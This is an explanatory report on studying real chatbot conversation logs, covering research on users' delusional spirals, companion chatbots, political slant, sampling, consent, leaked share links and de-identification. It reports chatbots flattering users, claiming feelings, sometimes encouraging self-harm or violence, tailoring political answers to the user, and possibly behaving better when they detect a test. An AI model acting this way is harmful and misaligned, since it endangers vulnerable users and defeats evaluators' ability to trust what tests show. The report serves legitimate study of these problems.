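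The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5 per cent of their messages. In all but one of the logs, the chatbot implied or stated that it had feelings or was conscious. The researchers confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4 per cent of these cases, and encouraged or enabled self-harm in 9.9 per cent. Users expressed violent thoughts about others in 82 messages, and the paper gives two figures, a third and 17 per cent, for how often the chatbot encouraged them. One participant died by suicide while messaging with the chatbot. Another began by writing fiction with it and came to believe that it was a sentient version of a character.

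These logs can't show how common such spirals are, because the team kept only those with signs of delusion. The team also didn't compare them with the logs of people who had come to no harm, so chatbots may flatter those users just as often. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the conversation tended to continue for more than twice as long as usual. Affection may keep people talking, or people already absorbed in a chatbot may be more likely to exchange affection with it.

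The software also made mistakes. On a test set of 560 messages, it matched the majority of human readers 77.9 per cent of the time. Two researchers read all 133 messages it had flagged for violent thoughts and confirmed only 82. They could check that many by hand, but not all 391,562 messages for 28 things.

*When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines companion chatbots. The team started with 553 transcripts donated by users of Character.AI and Replika, and kept 145 after removing those that were too short or whose role play had nothing to do with the user's own life. It added 386 transcripts from a study in which 110 people talked weekly for four weeks with a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and remembered earlier sessions.

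A Google model sorted each user message into one of five kinds, such as a request for help or distress about oneself, and each reply into one of seven, such as advice, a follow-up question or agreement. The team used these labels to estimate how likely each chatbot was to give each kind of reply to each kind of message. Their method was inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the preferences that would best explain observed behaviour. The estimates were about as good overall on transcripts held back for testing as simple counts of which reply followed which message, and better where examples were scarce.

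When people described inner distress, the GPT-4.1 chatbot was 25 percentage points more likely to give advice than Character.AI and 30 points more likely than Replika, which tended to ask questions. Most worryingly, the GPT-4.1 chatbot's probability of answering inner distress with a follow-up question fell by about 8 percentage points a week. Instead, it set limits or referred people elsewhere more often, and hardly any of this increase came from disagreeing with the user. The team found that changes in the kinds of messages users sent did not explain the decline.

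That result came from the four-week study, not from the donated chats. Donors gave an average of one or two usable transcripts each, too few to follow anyone from week to week. They also chose which chats to hand over, and the Character.AI chats involved 112 different characters whose settings the researchers could not see. The contrast between the services may therefore reflect differences in the donors, characters and circumstances as well as in the chatbots.

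### Political slant

Critics of chatbots' political influence would most like to know which way the replies lean in ordinary use. Zu's large study does not answer this, because it classified only the users' messages. But it found that nearly two thirds of the political messages asked for information or an explanation, so if chatbots slant their replies to real users, much of the slant will be in answers that look factual.

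Other researchers have studied chatbots' replies without real users. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) gave 43 models bills from Congress, Supreme Court cases and survey questions, and compared their answers with those of American legislators, judges and voters. The models looked mostly moderate on party issues compared with members of Congress, but all of them fell on the Democratic side compared with voters. An average could also hide strong positions. Mistral Large, for example, took liberal positions on healthcare and abortion and a strongly conservative one on policing. However, the researchers asked for one-word answers and often told the models to pretend to be voters, and few people use chatbots that way.

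*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, an audit from September 2026, comes closer to real use by simulating whole conversations. An invented user reveals a political identity through small talk, asks a political question and then presses twice for a direct answer. The experiment assigns the identity at random, so any difference in the replies beyond chance must come from what the user disclosed. The slant of the replies depended on the user. Grok even adjusted its position on gun control for users who had said nothing about guns.

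This kind of slant is hard to find in conversation logs. Suppose a chatbot moves its answers on gun control two points to the left for left-wing users and two points to the right for right-wing ones. If it talks to equal numbers of both, its average slant is zero. A reader who did not know the users' politics would call it balanced, and so would each user. The audit also compared releases of one product and found that its behaviour had changed while its average position stayed the same. To check for this slant in real conversations, researchers would need the replies and some knowledge of each user's politics, which they would often have to get from the chatbot's saved memories or from the users themselves.

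### How many conversations it takes

Suppose that in one conversation out of 10,000 a chatbot tells a tenant like Maria that an unlawful notice is valid. If ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users each had one conversation a week, 120,000 of them would get this wrong answer every week. The chance that a random sample of *n* conversations includes none of these answers is (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ, so a sample of about 30,000 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one.

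Measuring how often it happens takes far more conversations. If a sample contains *k* cases, the 95 per cent margin of error is roughly 1.96/√*k* times the estimated rate. Researchers need about 384 cases to bring that down to 10 per cent of the rate. If one conversation in 10,000 contains a case, they would have to go through about 3.8 million conversations to find that many.

| True rate | Random conversations for a 95% chance of seeing one case | Random conversations to estimate the rate within 10% |
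|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 38,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 384,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3.8 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 384 million |

A collection the size of The Washington Post's would probably contain about five of the bad answers. If it did, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between one in 29,000 and one in 4,000, even on the generous assumption that people share their chats at random. WildChat, with nearly 3.2 million conversations, is almost large enough for a good estimate, but it isn't a random sample of chatbot use either, and adding more conversations from the same source wouldn't make it random.

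Nobody can read 3.8 million conversations, so software has to screen them first. If it wrongly flagged only one harmless conversation in 1,000, it would raise about 3,800 false alarms, ten for every real case, and people would have to review them all. The calculations also assume that conversations are independent of one another. When problems are concentrated in a few people, as they were among the 19 in the study of delusions, thousands of conversations may provide little more information than a sample of a few people.

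Sampling is particularly bad at catching short failures. A random sample of 30,000 conversations spread evenly over a year would include about 55 from any 16-hour period, the length of Grok's July episode, and analysts might not read them for months. Public complaints from users expose such failures much faster. Sampling is better for finding a mistake that continues all year with few people noticing.

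### Why laboratory tests are not enough

Testers don't have to wait for rare cases. They could ask a chatbot Maria's question a thousand times, varying the town and notice period, and have a lawyer grade the answers, all without compromising any real tenant's privacy. This method is better for many questions about accuracy, which weakens the general argument for real logs.

The weakness of testing is that models may detect a test and behave better. A test question may be suspiciously tidy, describe an extreme dilemma or come with no history. The Center for Humane Technology notes that testers can try to disguise their tests better, but that conversations from ordinary use avoid the problem because there is no test to detect. Logs of those conversations would also help improve the tests, because the only way to find out whether simulated users behave like people is to compare them with people.

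A test can also examine the wrong thing even when the model does not detect it. Renault and colleagues repeated their fact-checks with versions of Grok that they reached through its API, the connection software developers use. These versions agreed with human fact-checkers more often than the Grok bot on X did, and about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another. Someone who tested only the API would have overestimated the accuracy of the answers people were getting on X. A test run the day before the May failure would also have missed it, because the instruction that caused it did not exist yet.

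### What a log cannot show

Maria's log ends when she closes the window. It shows that the chatbot suggested a tenants' advice centre, but not whether she called it or packed her things the next morning. One reader of the Center for Humane Technology's article objected that neither companies nor donors can provide information about what happens "after" and "around" a conversation, and suggested working with doctors. Moore and colleagues had no diagnoses or medical outcomes for their 19 participants. However, journalists had investigated and confirmed the events in some of the participants' logs, and the researchers interviewed many of the participants in a parallel project.

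Logs are also poor evidence that users changed their minds, since a user who writes "you're right" may only want to end the discussion. Slanted replies don't prove influence either. In an experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues, voters who discussed a policy issue with a model moved 3.5 percentage points towards its position on average, but all of this effect came from conversations in which the researchers had told the model to argue for one side. When the models talked as they normally would, the team detected no persuasion, and it could rule out even the smallest effect that it had decided beforehand to count as meaningful. The experiment doesn't settle what months of conversation might do, but someone who finds slant in the logs still has to show that it changed anyone's views.

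The hardest question is what would have happened without the chatbot. People had delusions about technology long before computers. A psychiatric study from 1919 described patients who believed an "influencing machine" was acting on them. Some of the 19 might have fallen ill anyway and built their beliefs around something else. Others might have been fine if the first reply to a strange idea had been sceptical. Even a close reading of their logs can't distinguish between these possibilities.

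An outside event can sometimes provide a comparison that the logs otherwise lack. Zu compared American conversations from just before and just after the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election for Donald Trump. After the call, Americans who talked politics with the chatbot stated opinions more often and in more heated language, and took more extreme positions. Conversations from other countries, which Zu used as a check, showed no comparable change, so the election result was probably the cause.

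Researchers could study a chatbot update in the same way, especially if the provider gave it to some users before others. If only the first group's messages changed immediately, the update would be the likely reason. Researchers would still be measuring what people type rather than what they do, and would need to know when each conversation took place and which chatbot version produced the replies. Of Zu's three collections, only WildChat had the times and rough locations that the election study required.

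## Collecting conversations with users' consent

WildChat has those details because its users agreed to share them, along with their conversations, before they typed anything. Other collectors ask while people are chatting, or years afterwards. People who agree beforehand can keep private matters out of their conversations. Asking afterwards gives researchers conversations that the request didn't influence, but people may have forgotten much of what they wrote.

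### Free access in exchange for publication

Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit laboratory, built WildChat by putting two free chatbots on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI's models wrote the replies. Visitors needed no account, but they had to consent twice to the collection and public release of their chats, according to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026). *WildChat* (2024) presented the first million conversations. The dataset has since grown to 4.7 million, and a smaller version has 3.2 million.

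The creators replaced each visitor's IP address with a hash, a code that hides the address but lets researchers link conversations that came from it. They kept the visitor's country and state. They also removed personal details from the text, and later removed some they had missed after other researchers found them.

*AI Fiction in the Wild* suggests that WildChat's free, anonymous access may have attracted people who had low incomes, lived in countries that ban ChatGPT, or wanted to push the model towards explicit or prohibited content. *Trust No Bot* (2024) likewise warns that such access may encourage sensitive or disallowed uses. So WildChat may well contain conversations that people wouldn't donate from their personal accounts. Maria would have had little reason to use it, because her own chatbot already knew her circumstances. Consent also means less when someone has no other way to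 use a good chatbot.

WildChat is not much use for following individuals, because about 95 per cent of its users had only one conversation, as Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues found in *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026). *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes in daily conversations and addresses late in the period, and its analysis leaves out everything from September 2024 onwards to avoid most of the traffic that wasn't really conversation. The collection runs to 31 July 2025, so the part that researchers can trust may end almost a year before that.

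### Sites for comparing chatbots

The Berkeley researchers who had trained the Vicuna model on shared ChatGPT conversations put it online for anyone to try. They also ran Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors ask two models the same question and vote for the better answer. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) released a million conversations from these sites in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*. Visitors had consented by accepting terms of use that allowed publication. The team tried to remove all conversations containing identifying information but kept unsafe ones so others could study them. OpenAI's moderation software flagged about 5 per cent of the conversations.

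The collection covers 25 models, but one version of Vicuna, the default on the site, accounts for nearly half of the conversations. GPT-4 has 7,304 and Claude 2 has 2,241. All of the conversations date from April to August 2023, so the recorded answers don't show what chatbots tell people today. Researchers can still put the same questions to newer models, as Zheng and colleagues suggest.

The site later became LMArena, and LMArena (2025) released 140,000 newer conversations, from 17 April to 25 July of that year. LMArena told users in its *FAQ* that it might post their conversations online but never shared personal information, "just the conversation and votes". This is true only if the conversations contain nothing personal. Arena, as the site is now called, advises people in a later version to leave out sensitive information. This is more candid, but people who follow the advice will leave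 out the sort of thing that worries the chatbots' critics.

The French government runs a similar site. Visitors tick a box agreeing to the reuse of their data and can then start typing without an account (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, *compar:IA*, 2026). Between October 2024 and 7 February 2026, they entered more than 600,000 prompts, about 89 per cent of them in French. By the end of that period, they could choose among 104 models.

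Before publication, a language model checks every conversation for personal or sensitive information. The team leaves out any conversation that contains some, which removes about 5 per cent of the total. The team considered masking only the sensitive words, but decided that this could miss details or distort the meaning. Anyone who spots something the model missed can report it on a public form. Researchers can apply for the raw data.

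This is probably the most careful of the large public collections, and it would almost certainly exclude Maria. That protects her but leaves few conversations like hers in the public files. The files are also atypical in subject, as nearly a third of the prompts concern science, technology or education, perhaps because schools and universities use the site so much. The team expected more than 1.5 million students to use it in 2026 through a national digital-skills course. A student who ticks the box because the lesson requires it has not agreed in quite the same way as a curious visitor.

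### Browser add-ons and uploaded histories

People who share conversations through a browser add-on can keep using their usual chatbot. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) describes an add-on that works with ChatGPT and with two common types of website for trying out models. Users first accept terms explaining that their conversations will become public. A banner then appears whenever the add-on is recording, with a button to stop it.

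Conversations stay on the user's computer for 24 hours, where the user can read and delete them. The add-on then uploads the rest to a server, where a program removes names, addresses, phone numbers and similar details, and the team checks the data by hand before each release. The delay is a good idea, but it helps only people who use it, because chats are published unless the user deletes them. When ten people tried the add-on, half said they had opened the list to rate or delete any of their chats.

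The ShareLM collection had more than 2.3 million conversations in 2024, but most came from existing collections such as WildChat. ShareLM's add-on had few users. An older add-on, ShareGPT, gathered over 400,000 ChatGPT conversations, and 90,000 of them became a public dataset before the service closed.

The richest data comes from people who download their entire chat history and upload it to researchers. Karnam and colleagues recruited 300 ChatGPT users who used their right under European data protection law to obtain their data. Donors received $5 for their conversations and $2 for completing a survey. The team did not collect the file containing donors' names and contact details, and it will delete the histories within three years of the project's end. The histories covered 714 days on average, and conversations averaged six exchanges, compared with 2.6 in a sample of WildChat's heaviest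 users.

For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected the chat histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. A script on each participant's device removed names and email addresses before the upload. The researchers considered publishing the conversations, as WildChat's creators had done, but decided against it. The histories covered several years and were linked to each person's age, gender and country, which made people easier to identify than in WildChat, where a conversation usually stands alone. Participants had also agreed to research but not to publication. The researchers released only labels, such as the topic and month of each conversation, and academics can apply to read a limited part of the text.

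*LLMs as Oracles* (2026), a study with 52 participants, describes a tool that accepts ChatGPT or Claude histories and shows donors an analysis of how they use AI. The analysis may be a better reason to take part than $5, and seeing it might also remind people what they have handed over.

Researchers don't always ask for consent. For *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 142,808 conversations with five chatbots from share links. They treated the conversations as public because users had created the links themselves, and used software to remove names, phone numbers and other identifying details. The table includes their collection for comparison.

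| Collection | How users agreed | Size | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Consented twice before chatting | 4.7 million conversations | March 2023 to July 2025 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Accepted the website's terms | 1 million conversations | April to August 2023 |
| compar:IA | Ticked a box before chatting | Over 600,000 prompts | From October 2024; still growing in February 2026 |
| ShareLM | Accepted terms, then had 24 hours to delete chats | Over 2.3 million conversations, mostly from other collections | Varies by source; collection described in August 2024 |
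| Karnam and colleagues | Gave informed consent and uploaded their history | 300 people, 138,000 conversations | December 2022 to January 2026 |
| Roy Chowdhury and Garimella | Gave consent and uploaded their history | 1,252 people, 202,590 conversations | December 2022 to February 2026 |
| ShareChat | Created a share link, but did not agree to research | 142,808 conversations | April 2023 to October 2025 |

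The public collections go out of date quickly. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (November 2026) relied on WildChat and ShareChat, whose newest conversations were then more than a year old. WildChat ends just before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The uploaded histories include conversations with GPT-5, but the public can't read them.

### When people with secrets donate less

Suppose 10,000 people use a chatbot, and 2,000 of them have had a conversation as sensitive as Maria's. Researchers ask all 10,000 to donate their histories, and the 2,000 with something sensitive to hide agree less often than the rest.

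| | Users | Share who donate | Donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had a sensitive conversation | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |
| Did not | 8,000 | 30% | 2,400 |
| Total | 10,000 | 26% | 2,600 |

Only 200 of the 2,600 donors, or 7.7 per cent, have had a sensitive conversation, compared with 20 per cent of all users. In general, if a share *p* of users has had one, and these users donate at rate *a* while the others donate at rate *b*, their share among the donors is *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*). This share does not depend on how many people are asked, so asking more would not bring it closer to the true figure.

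The error also affects estimates of harm. Suppose the chatbot has given dangerous advice to 5 per cent of the people with sensitive conversations and to 1 per cent of the others. Then 180 people in 10,000, or 1.8 per cent, have received dangerous advice. Among the donors, 34 in 2,600 have, or 1.3 per cent, so the researchers would underestimate the rate by more than a quarter.

If they knew the two donation rates, they could correct for this by counting each sensitive donor ten times and each of the others three and a third times. That works here only because the example assumes donors are like everyone else in their group. If people who received dangerous advice are especially reluctant to donate, perhaps because they are ashamed of having followed it, the corrected figure will still be too low.

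An overall donation rate of 26 per cent is realistic. In an earlier project described in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), 767 of 2,884 people, or 27 per cent, completed the study and donated their ChatGPT histories. The assumption about who refuses is less certain. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) compared 237 participants who donated their Character.AI chats with others who did not. Participants who disclosed more about themselves to chatbots were more likely to donate, and those with higher well-being were less likely to.

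If the donation rates in the example were reversed, 600 of the 1,400 donors would have had a sensitive conversation, or 43 per cent, more than twice the true share. So researchers can't assume that donated chats are less sensitive than the rest. Character.AI users who tell a chatbot a lot may be more willing to donate because they are more open people, and because this study let them remove sensitive passages first. The researchers could check for bias because non-donors had also answered their questions, and they adjusted their results using a statistical model of who donates. Anyone who collects chats without surveying the people who refuse can't do this.

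Public collections differ in similar ways. Using OpenAI's moderation software, Yan and colleagues flagged 2.9 per cent of user messages in ShareChat as toxic, while WildChat's creators had reported 6.05 per cent in their collection. Presumably, people share conversations they are happy for someone to see, and some seek out an anonymous chatbot for conversations they wouldn't want to share. Yan and colleagues don't treat either collection as representative of ordinary use, and suggest using both.

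### Publishing by mistake

People who donate their conversations to researchers at least know they are taking part in a study. Between June 2025 and July 2026, users of four chatbots found that pressing a share button had exposed their conversations to far more people than they intended.

Meta's AI app showed a public feed of users' conversations on its home page. In June 2025 journalists reported that people were posting humiliating secrets there without realising it. Willison (2025), in *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy preferences*, reproduced the app's sharing screen as it looked that August. One option, "Post to feed", came with an explanation that anyone could see the conversation, and the other created a link for specific people. Google also indexed posts from the feed, so they could appear in search results.

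Meta said that nothing reached the feed unless the user chose to post it. Willison, a software developer, thought the wording was excellent, although Meta might have improved it since June. He objected that among millions of users, some will always press a button without understanding what it does. Meta's case is the most instructive of the four because it suggests that a clear label may not be enough.

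ChatGPT's screen was harder to understand. A user who had created a public link saw an unticked box labelled "Make this chat discoverable", with the words "Allows it to be shown in web searches" underneath. The business magazine Fast Company found thousands of these chats through Google, about 4,500 by the first count. OpenAI initially called the label "sufficiently clear", according to *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google* (Morris, 2025). On 31 July 2025 it withdrew the option, saying that people had too many opportunities to share things by accident. A researcher had meanwhile copied a much larger set. 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* reported that this set included intimate conversations and apparent contracts.

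Willison explained how users could have misread the box, which had puzzled some commentators. To understand it, a user had to know that a link can be hard to guess without being private, that "web searches" meant Google and its rivals, not a search within ChatGPT, and that websites can choose which pages search engines show. "Discoverable" is also a technical term. He added that hardly anybody sending a chat to a friend would also want it on Google, so people may have assumed that the box couldn't mean that it would appear there.

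Musk used OpenAI's trouble to promote Grok. Within weeks it emerged that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 Grok chats, as Nolan reported in *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot* (2025). Pressing "share" created a page on Grok's website that search engines could index, and the screen did not warn users that the chat could become public. The chats included medical questions and at least one password. Two users whom Forbes contacted did not know that anyone could read theirs. xAI did not immediately respond to Fortune's questions. It had the weakest defence of the four companies because it had not given users even a confusing choice about making their chats public.

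In July 2026 a Reddit user found that a Google search for addresses beginning with "claude.ai/share" returned many Claude conversations, as Horne reported in *Ever shared a Claude chat?* (2026). Chats without a share link did not appear. Reddit users said that they had found cryptocurrency wallets and Social Security numbers in the chats, and that people had meant to share them only with particular recipients.

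Anthropic replied that nobody could guess the links, that it did not give search engines lists of them, and that people who share a conversation are making it public. Google replied that website owners decide what search engines may index. Both companies thought that users might have posted the links on public websites, where search engines found them. Even if that is true, it doesn't settle who was at fault, because Anthropic had a year's warning from the other three cases.

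Some of the 370,000 Grok chats must have come from people who didn't mind strangers reading them, and the search results don't show which ones. None of these figures can therefore be read as the number of chats made public by mistake.

### Why shared chats stay online

Suppose Maria sends a share link to her sister, who posts it in a public tenants' forum to ask whether the chatbot is right. A search engine's crawler, a program that follows links from page to page, finds the link there. The chatbot's owner can try two ways of keeping Maria's page out of the search results, but the more familiar one may not work.

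The familiar way to keep crawlers out is a file called robots.txt, which lists the parts of a website they should not open. A search engine that follows it won't open Maria's conversation, but it can still list the page's address, usually without a description, because it found the link on the forum. It may also use the link's text as a title, so if her sister wrote "eviction advice for Maria", those words could appear in the results.

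A "noindex" tag is an instruction to search engines not to list a page, placed in the page or in the information sent with it. A crawler has to open the page to find the tag, so if the owner also blocks the page with robots.txt, the crawler can't read the tag and the search engine may still list the address. To keep shared chats out of search results, the provider should therefore put a noindex tag on each one and let crawlers open them.

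Google recommends the noindex tag to website owners and told Horne that it always respects their instructions. If so, a noindex tag that Google could read on every shared chat would have kept Claude's links out of its results, even when users posted them on forums. Anthropic withheld a list of the links, but search engines can still find them in other ways. The tag is only a request to search engines, however. Anyone with the link can still read the conversation, and crawlers that ignore the tag can copy it.

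Removing a page from Google's results also doesn't remove copies elsewhere. The Internet Archive, a non-profit library, keeps copies of web pages so that people can see them after the originals change or disappear. A researcher found more than 130,000 chats there from Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and other services, according to 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats*. Even if OpenAI had Google drop a page and Maria deleted the shared link, the archived copy could remain until somebody asked the archive to take it down.

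Yan and colleagues built ShareChat by searching the same archive for addresses that matched the five services' share links, then automatically opening the pages and saving the conversations. They stress that they did not bypass any login, that their university's ethics board approved the work, and that their licence forbids attempts to identify people. But someone who makes a link for a friend has agreed to let that friend read the chat, and probably hasn't considered that strangers might download it as part of a dataset. Deleting the link afterwards doesn't remove the downloaded copy.

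### What valid consent would need

Pressing a share button counts as consent to publication only if Maria knows who could read the conversation and what they could do with it. The label "Anyone with the link" is not enough if search engines may list the page and archives may copy it. A better label might be "Only the person you send this to", which the provider would have to enforce by requiring the recipient to log in. If Maria did want to publish, she could choose that separately, on a screen that showed her chat as a stranger would see it in a Google search.

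Researchers also have to be clear about who will see the data and what it will be used for. For *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research*, researchers went back to the 767 people who had given them ChatGPT histories and invited them to a new study. They then linked those histories to records of paid survey work that the donors provided. The new consent form did not specifically mention the link. Many donors might have agreed if it had been explained, but combining two sets of records can reveal things that neither does alone. In this case, it could reveal whether people had used ChatGPT to do work they were paid for.

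A preview would let Maria check what she was about to release. She may remember the chatbot's last answer but forget that she mentioned her pregnancy thirty messages earlier. She could reread a single chat, but rereading a whole history isn't realistic. The donors in Karnam and colleagues' study each handed over an average of about 2,750 exchanges, and people are unlikely to read that much for $5. A useful preview would have to search the history for names, health problems and other sensitive topics, show the donor what it found, and leave those conversations out unless she put them back in. Running the search on her own device would avoid sending the sensitive chats to researchers before she had decided.

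Researchers can easily promise that participants may withdraw, but deleting their conversations can be hard. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) describes a consent form that let participants withdraw at any time but explained that the researchers could not delete their histories afterwards, because they kept no record of whose history was whose. The lack of a record protected participants' anonymity. ShareLM avoids the deletion problem by giving each user a random code, which they can quote to ask for deletion without giving a name.

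ShareLM's creators warn that once they have released a conversation, somebody has very likely saved a copy. The same applies to any public collection. Donors can fully withdraw a conversation only while the collector controls all the copies, so consent to publication is close to permanent. Collectors should tell donors this on the consent screen, before they agree. A waiting period longer than ShareLM's 24 hours would help people who have second thoughts a week later, but not someone whose circumstances change after a year, such as a user who decides to stand for election.

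Maria can't consent for the other people in her log. *Value Faces* (2026), a study of chats between people, shows one way to reduce the harm. Participants previewed their messages before uploading them. The researchers replaced the names of everyone who took part in a chat with labels such as "conversation partner", and deleted the text after software had rated it. Replacing names is easier there because a messaging app records who wrote each message. Maria's landlord appears in the middle of her sentences and in a photographed letter. Her partner and son may appear without names, but anyone who knows her would still recognise them.

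It is also impractical to ask everyone mentioned in a conversation for permission. Asking the landlord would tell him that Maria has been seeking advice about the eviction, which could make things worse for her. Her son is too young to agree. The collector would have to delete the letter and the passages about other people, or keep the text from the public as Roy Chowdhury and Garimella did. The collector should also give people who find themselves in somebody else's conversation a way to have it removed. Anyone can use ShareLM's contact form, for example, to report a conversation that violates another person's privacy, but Maria's landlord would first have to discover that the conversation was there.

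## What conversations reveal and how far identities can be removed

Maria's landlord may never find a published chat that mentions him, so his protection, like hers, depends mostly on what the collector removes before publication and whether the remaining details still identify them.

### How much people disclose

The largest measurement comes from *Chatbot Confessions* (Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 100,342 chats that people had made public through share links. The team collected them in August 2025 from search engines and web archives. Of these chats, 87,035 came from ChatGPT, 10,736 from Gemini and 2,571 from Microsoft's Copilot. The team checked only what users had written.

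A program first searched for text with a fixed format, such as email addresses, phone numbers and Social Security numbers, and replaced each item with a code. A language model running on the team's own machine then checked the rest for disclosures with no fixed format, such as an illness or an employer, and for details that together might identify someone.

The model scored each disclosure from 1 to 4 on three scales: how sensitive the information was, how directly it pointed to a person, and whether the user revealed the information itself or only mentioned that kind of information. A highest score of 1 or 2 meant low risk, 3 meant medium and 4 meant high. The risk was critical if the user revealed actual information that was highly sensitive or concerned health or a child. Typing your Social Security number is critical, but asking about the format of such numbers counts as high, so the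 "high" group probably includes some harmless chats.

The software found at least one disclosure in 8,131 conversations, or 8.1 per cent. Of the 9,623 disclosures, 76.1 per cent were low risk, 20.6 per cent high and 2.6 per cent critical. Locations were the most common kind, followed by names, jobs and other personal details. The rate was 7 per cent for ChatGPT, 10 per cent for Gemini and 37 per cent for Copilot. The Copilot sample is small and may be unusual, but the gap is a reason not to quote a single figure for all chatbots.

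The true rate may be much higher than 8.1 per cent. Three experts checked 200 of the conversations and decided that 100 contained private information. The software had found 69 of these and had wrongly flagged 14 others. It had flagged nothing in the remaining 117, but the experts found private information in 31 of them. If those 117 were typical of the conversations the software didn't flag, about 31 per cent of the whole collection contains private information. The software tended to miss job titles and employers, and to flag place names that identified nobody.

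Disclosures were more common in long conversations. When a user had written more than about 15,000 characters, the software split the text into segments, and 20 per cent of these chats contained a disclosure, 2.5 times the rate for shorter ones. Beyond 12 segments, the rate was often close to half or higher. Mollaeefar and colleagues suggest that people may become less careful as they go on, but longer texts also offer more opportunities for disclosure. If each segment had the same 8 per cent chance of a disclosure as a short chat, a chat of 12 segments would have a 63 per cent chance, so length alone could explain the pattern. The timing of the disclosures is better evidence of growing carelessness. In the 407 long chats with disclosures, 60 per cent of the disclosures came in the last quarter. The team accepts that this could have another cause, because some tasks call for specific details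 only near the end.

Other studies have produced very different figures, largely because they counted different things.

| Study | Chats examined | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Trust No Bot* | A sample of WildChat, after its creators had removed personal details | Names, organisations, contact details and similar items, including some fictional ones | Over 70% of queries |
| Mollaeefar and colleagues | 100,342 shared chats | Private information about real people | 8.1% of conversations |
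| Karnam and colleagues | 300 donated ChatGPT histories | Personal data as European law defines it | 35% of conversations |
| Zaman and Garimella | Donated ChatGPT histories with 1.24 million messages | Personal information in 20 categories, including moods and habits | 34.5% of messages |
| *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* | 179,057 ChatGPT conversations | Explicit personal health information | 21.3% of conversations |

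The 2024 figure of seven in ten WildChat queries looks the most alarming, but it includes many from people writing stories, because the detector could not tell fictional characters from real people. The detector also mistook pieces of computer code for web addresses. *Trust No Bot* is more useful on where personal details turn up. Nearly half of the translation requests contained some, presumably because people paste in letters and documents. Almost 15 per cent of queries touched on a sensitive topic, such as drug use or sexual preferences, which software built to find names and numbers does not look for.

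Donated histories show the same weakness in that software. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026), a study of donors in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, found that personal identifiers made up only 2 per cent of the disclosures. Work and education made up 25 per cent, lifestyle 19 per cent and state of mind 12 per cent. A collector could not solve the problem by leaving out the early chats in which people introduce themselves, because people kept disclosing things at much the same pace. On average, the first half of a donor's history held 52 per cent of the messages with personal information.

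How much health information a study finds can depend on the source of its chats. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports personal health information in about one ChatGPT conversation in five, whereas Mollaeefar and colleagues classed only 327 disclosures as mainly about health, about one for every 300 shared chats. Different definitions must explain some of the gap, since the first study also counted fitness questions that mentioned the user's age or job. But people probably also avoid creating share links for conversations about their health. An archive of private logs would then be more sensitive than any collection of shared chats would suggest.

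### People who never used the chatbot

Users reveal other people's information about as often as anything about themselves. Karnam and colleagues found details about family or friends in 12.8 per cent of exchanges, almost the same share as for locations and slightly more than for health. Mollaeefar and colleagues detected the names of both users and other people. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, 8.6 per cent of the health disclosures named a hospital or doctor.

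Many of these disclosures happen during ordinary work. One WildChat user asked for help with a reference letter and included a student's mark. Another pasted in a message naming the person who had agreed to a lower price in a business deal. Neither the student nor the person named in the message chose to use the chatbot or benefited from its answer.

De-identification often starts with the user's account details, but removing those doesn't protect the people a user mentions. Replacing Maria's IP address with a code hides where she connected from but leaves her landlord's name in the text. His name can also identify her, because he may have only one tenant who is a nurse. Even a collector who has promised to protect only Maria therefore has to remove details about her landlord.

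### De-identification step by step

A careful collector first detects the details that could identify someone. Fixed patterns work well for phone and bank card numbers. Software trained to recognise names can find people, places and organisations in ordinary sentences, but it struggles with misspellings and with chats that mix languages or contain code. A language model can also pick out identifying phrases that contain no name, such as "the only midwife on the island".

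The collector then masks or replaces what the software has found. Blanking out every name makes a conversation hard to follow, so labels such as "person 1" and "person 2" are better for showing who did what. Invented names also help hide any real name the software misses, because a reader can't tell it from the false ones around it. But a researcher may mistake an invented detail for a fact, so anyone using the data has to know what the collector replaced.

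Places and dates need different treatment because they must keep some of their meaning. The collector can change Maria's town to a region, "11.40 on Tuesday evening" to a month, and "three months pregnant" to "pregnant". Moving every date in her log by the same number of days would keep the intervals between them. But tenancy law may differ between regions, and the notice period depends on dates. If the collector generalises too much, a lawyer cannot tell whether the chatbot's answer was right.

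Collectors may have to remove rare conversations entirely. In a table of ages and postcodes, they can remove every combination shared by fewer than, say, ten people. That rule doesn't apply directly to text, because almost every long conversation is unique. Collectors have to choose some features, such as topic, occupation and region, and drop the chats whose combination is too unusual. This tends to remove the strange cases that are of most interest to someone looking for rare harms, as does the French comparison site's blunter rule of dropping every chat with personal information.

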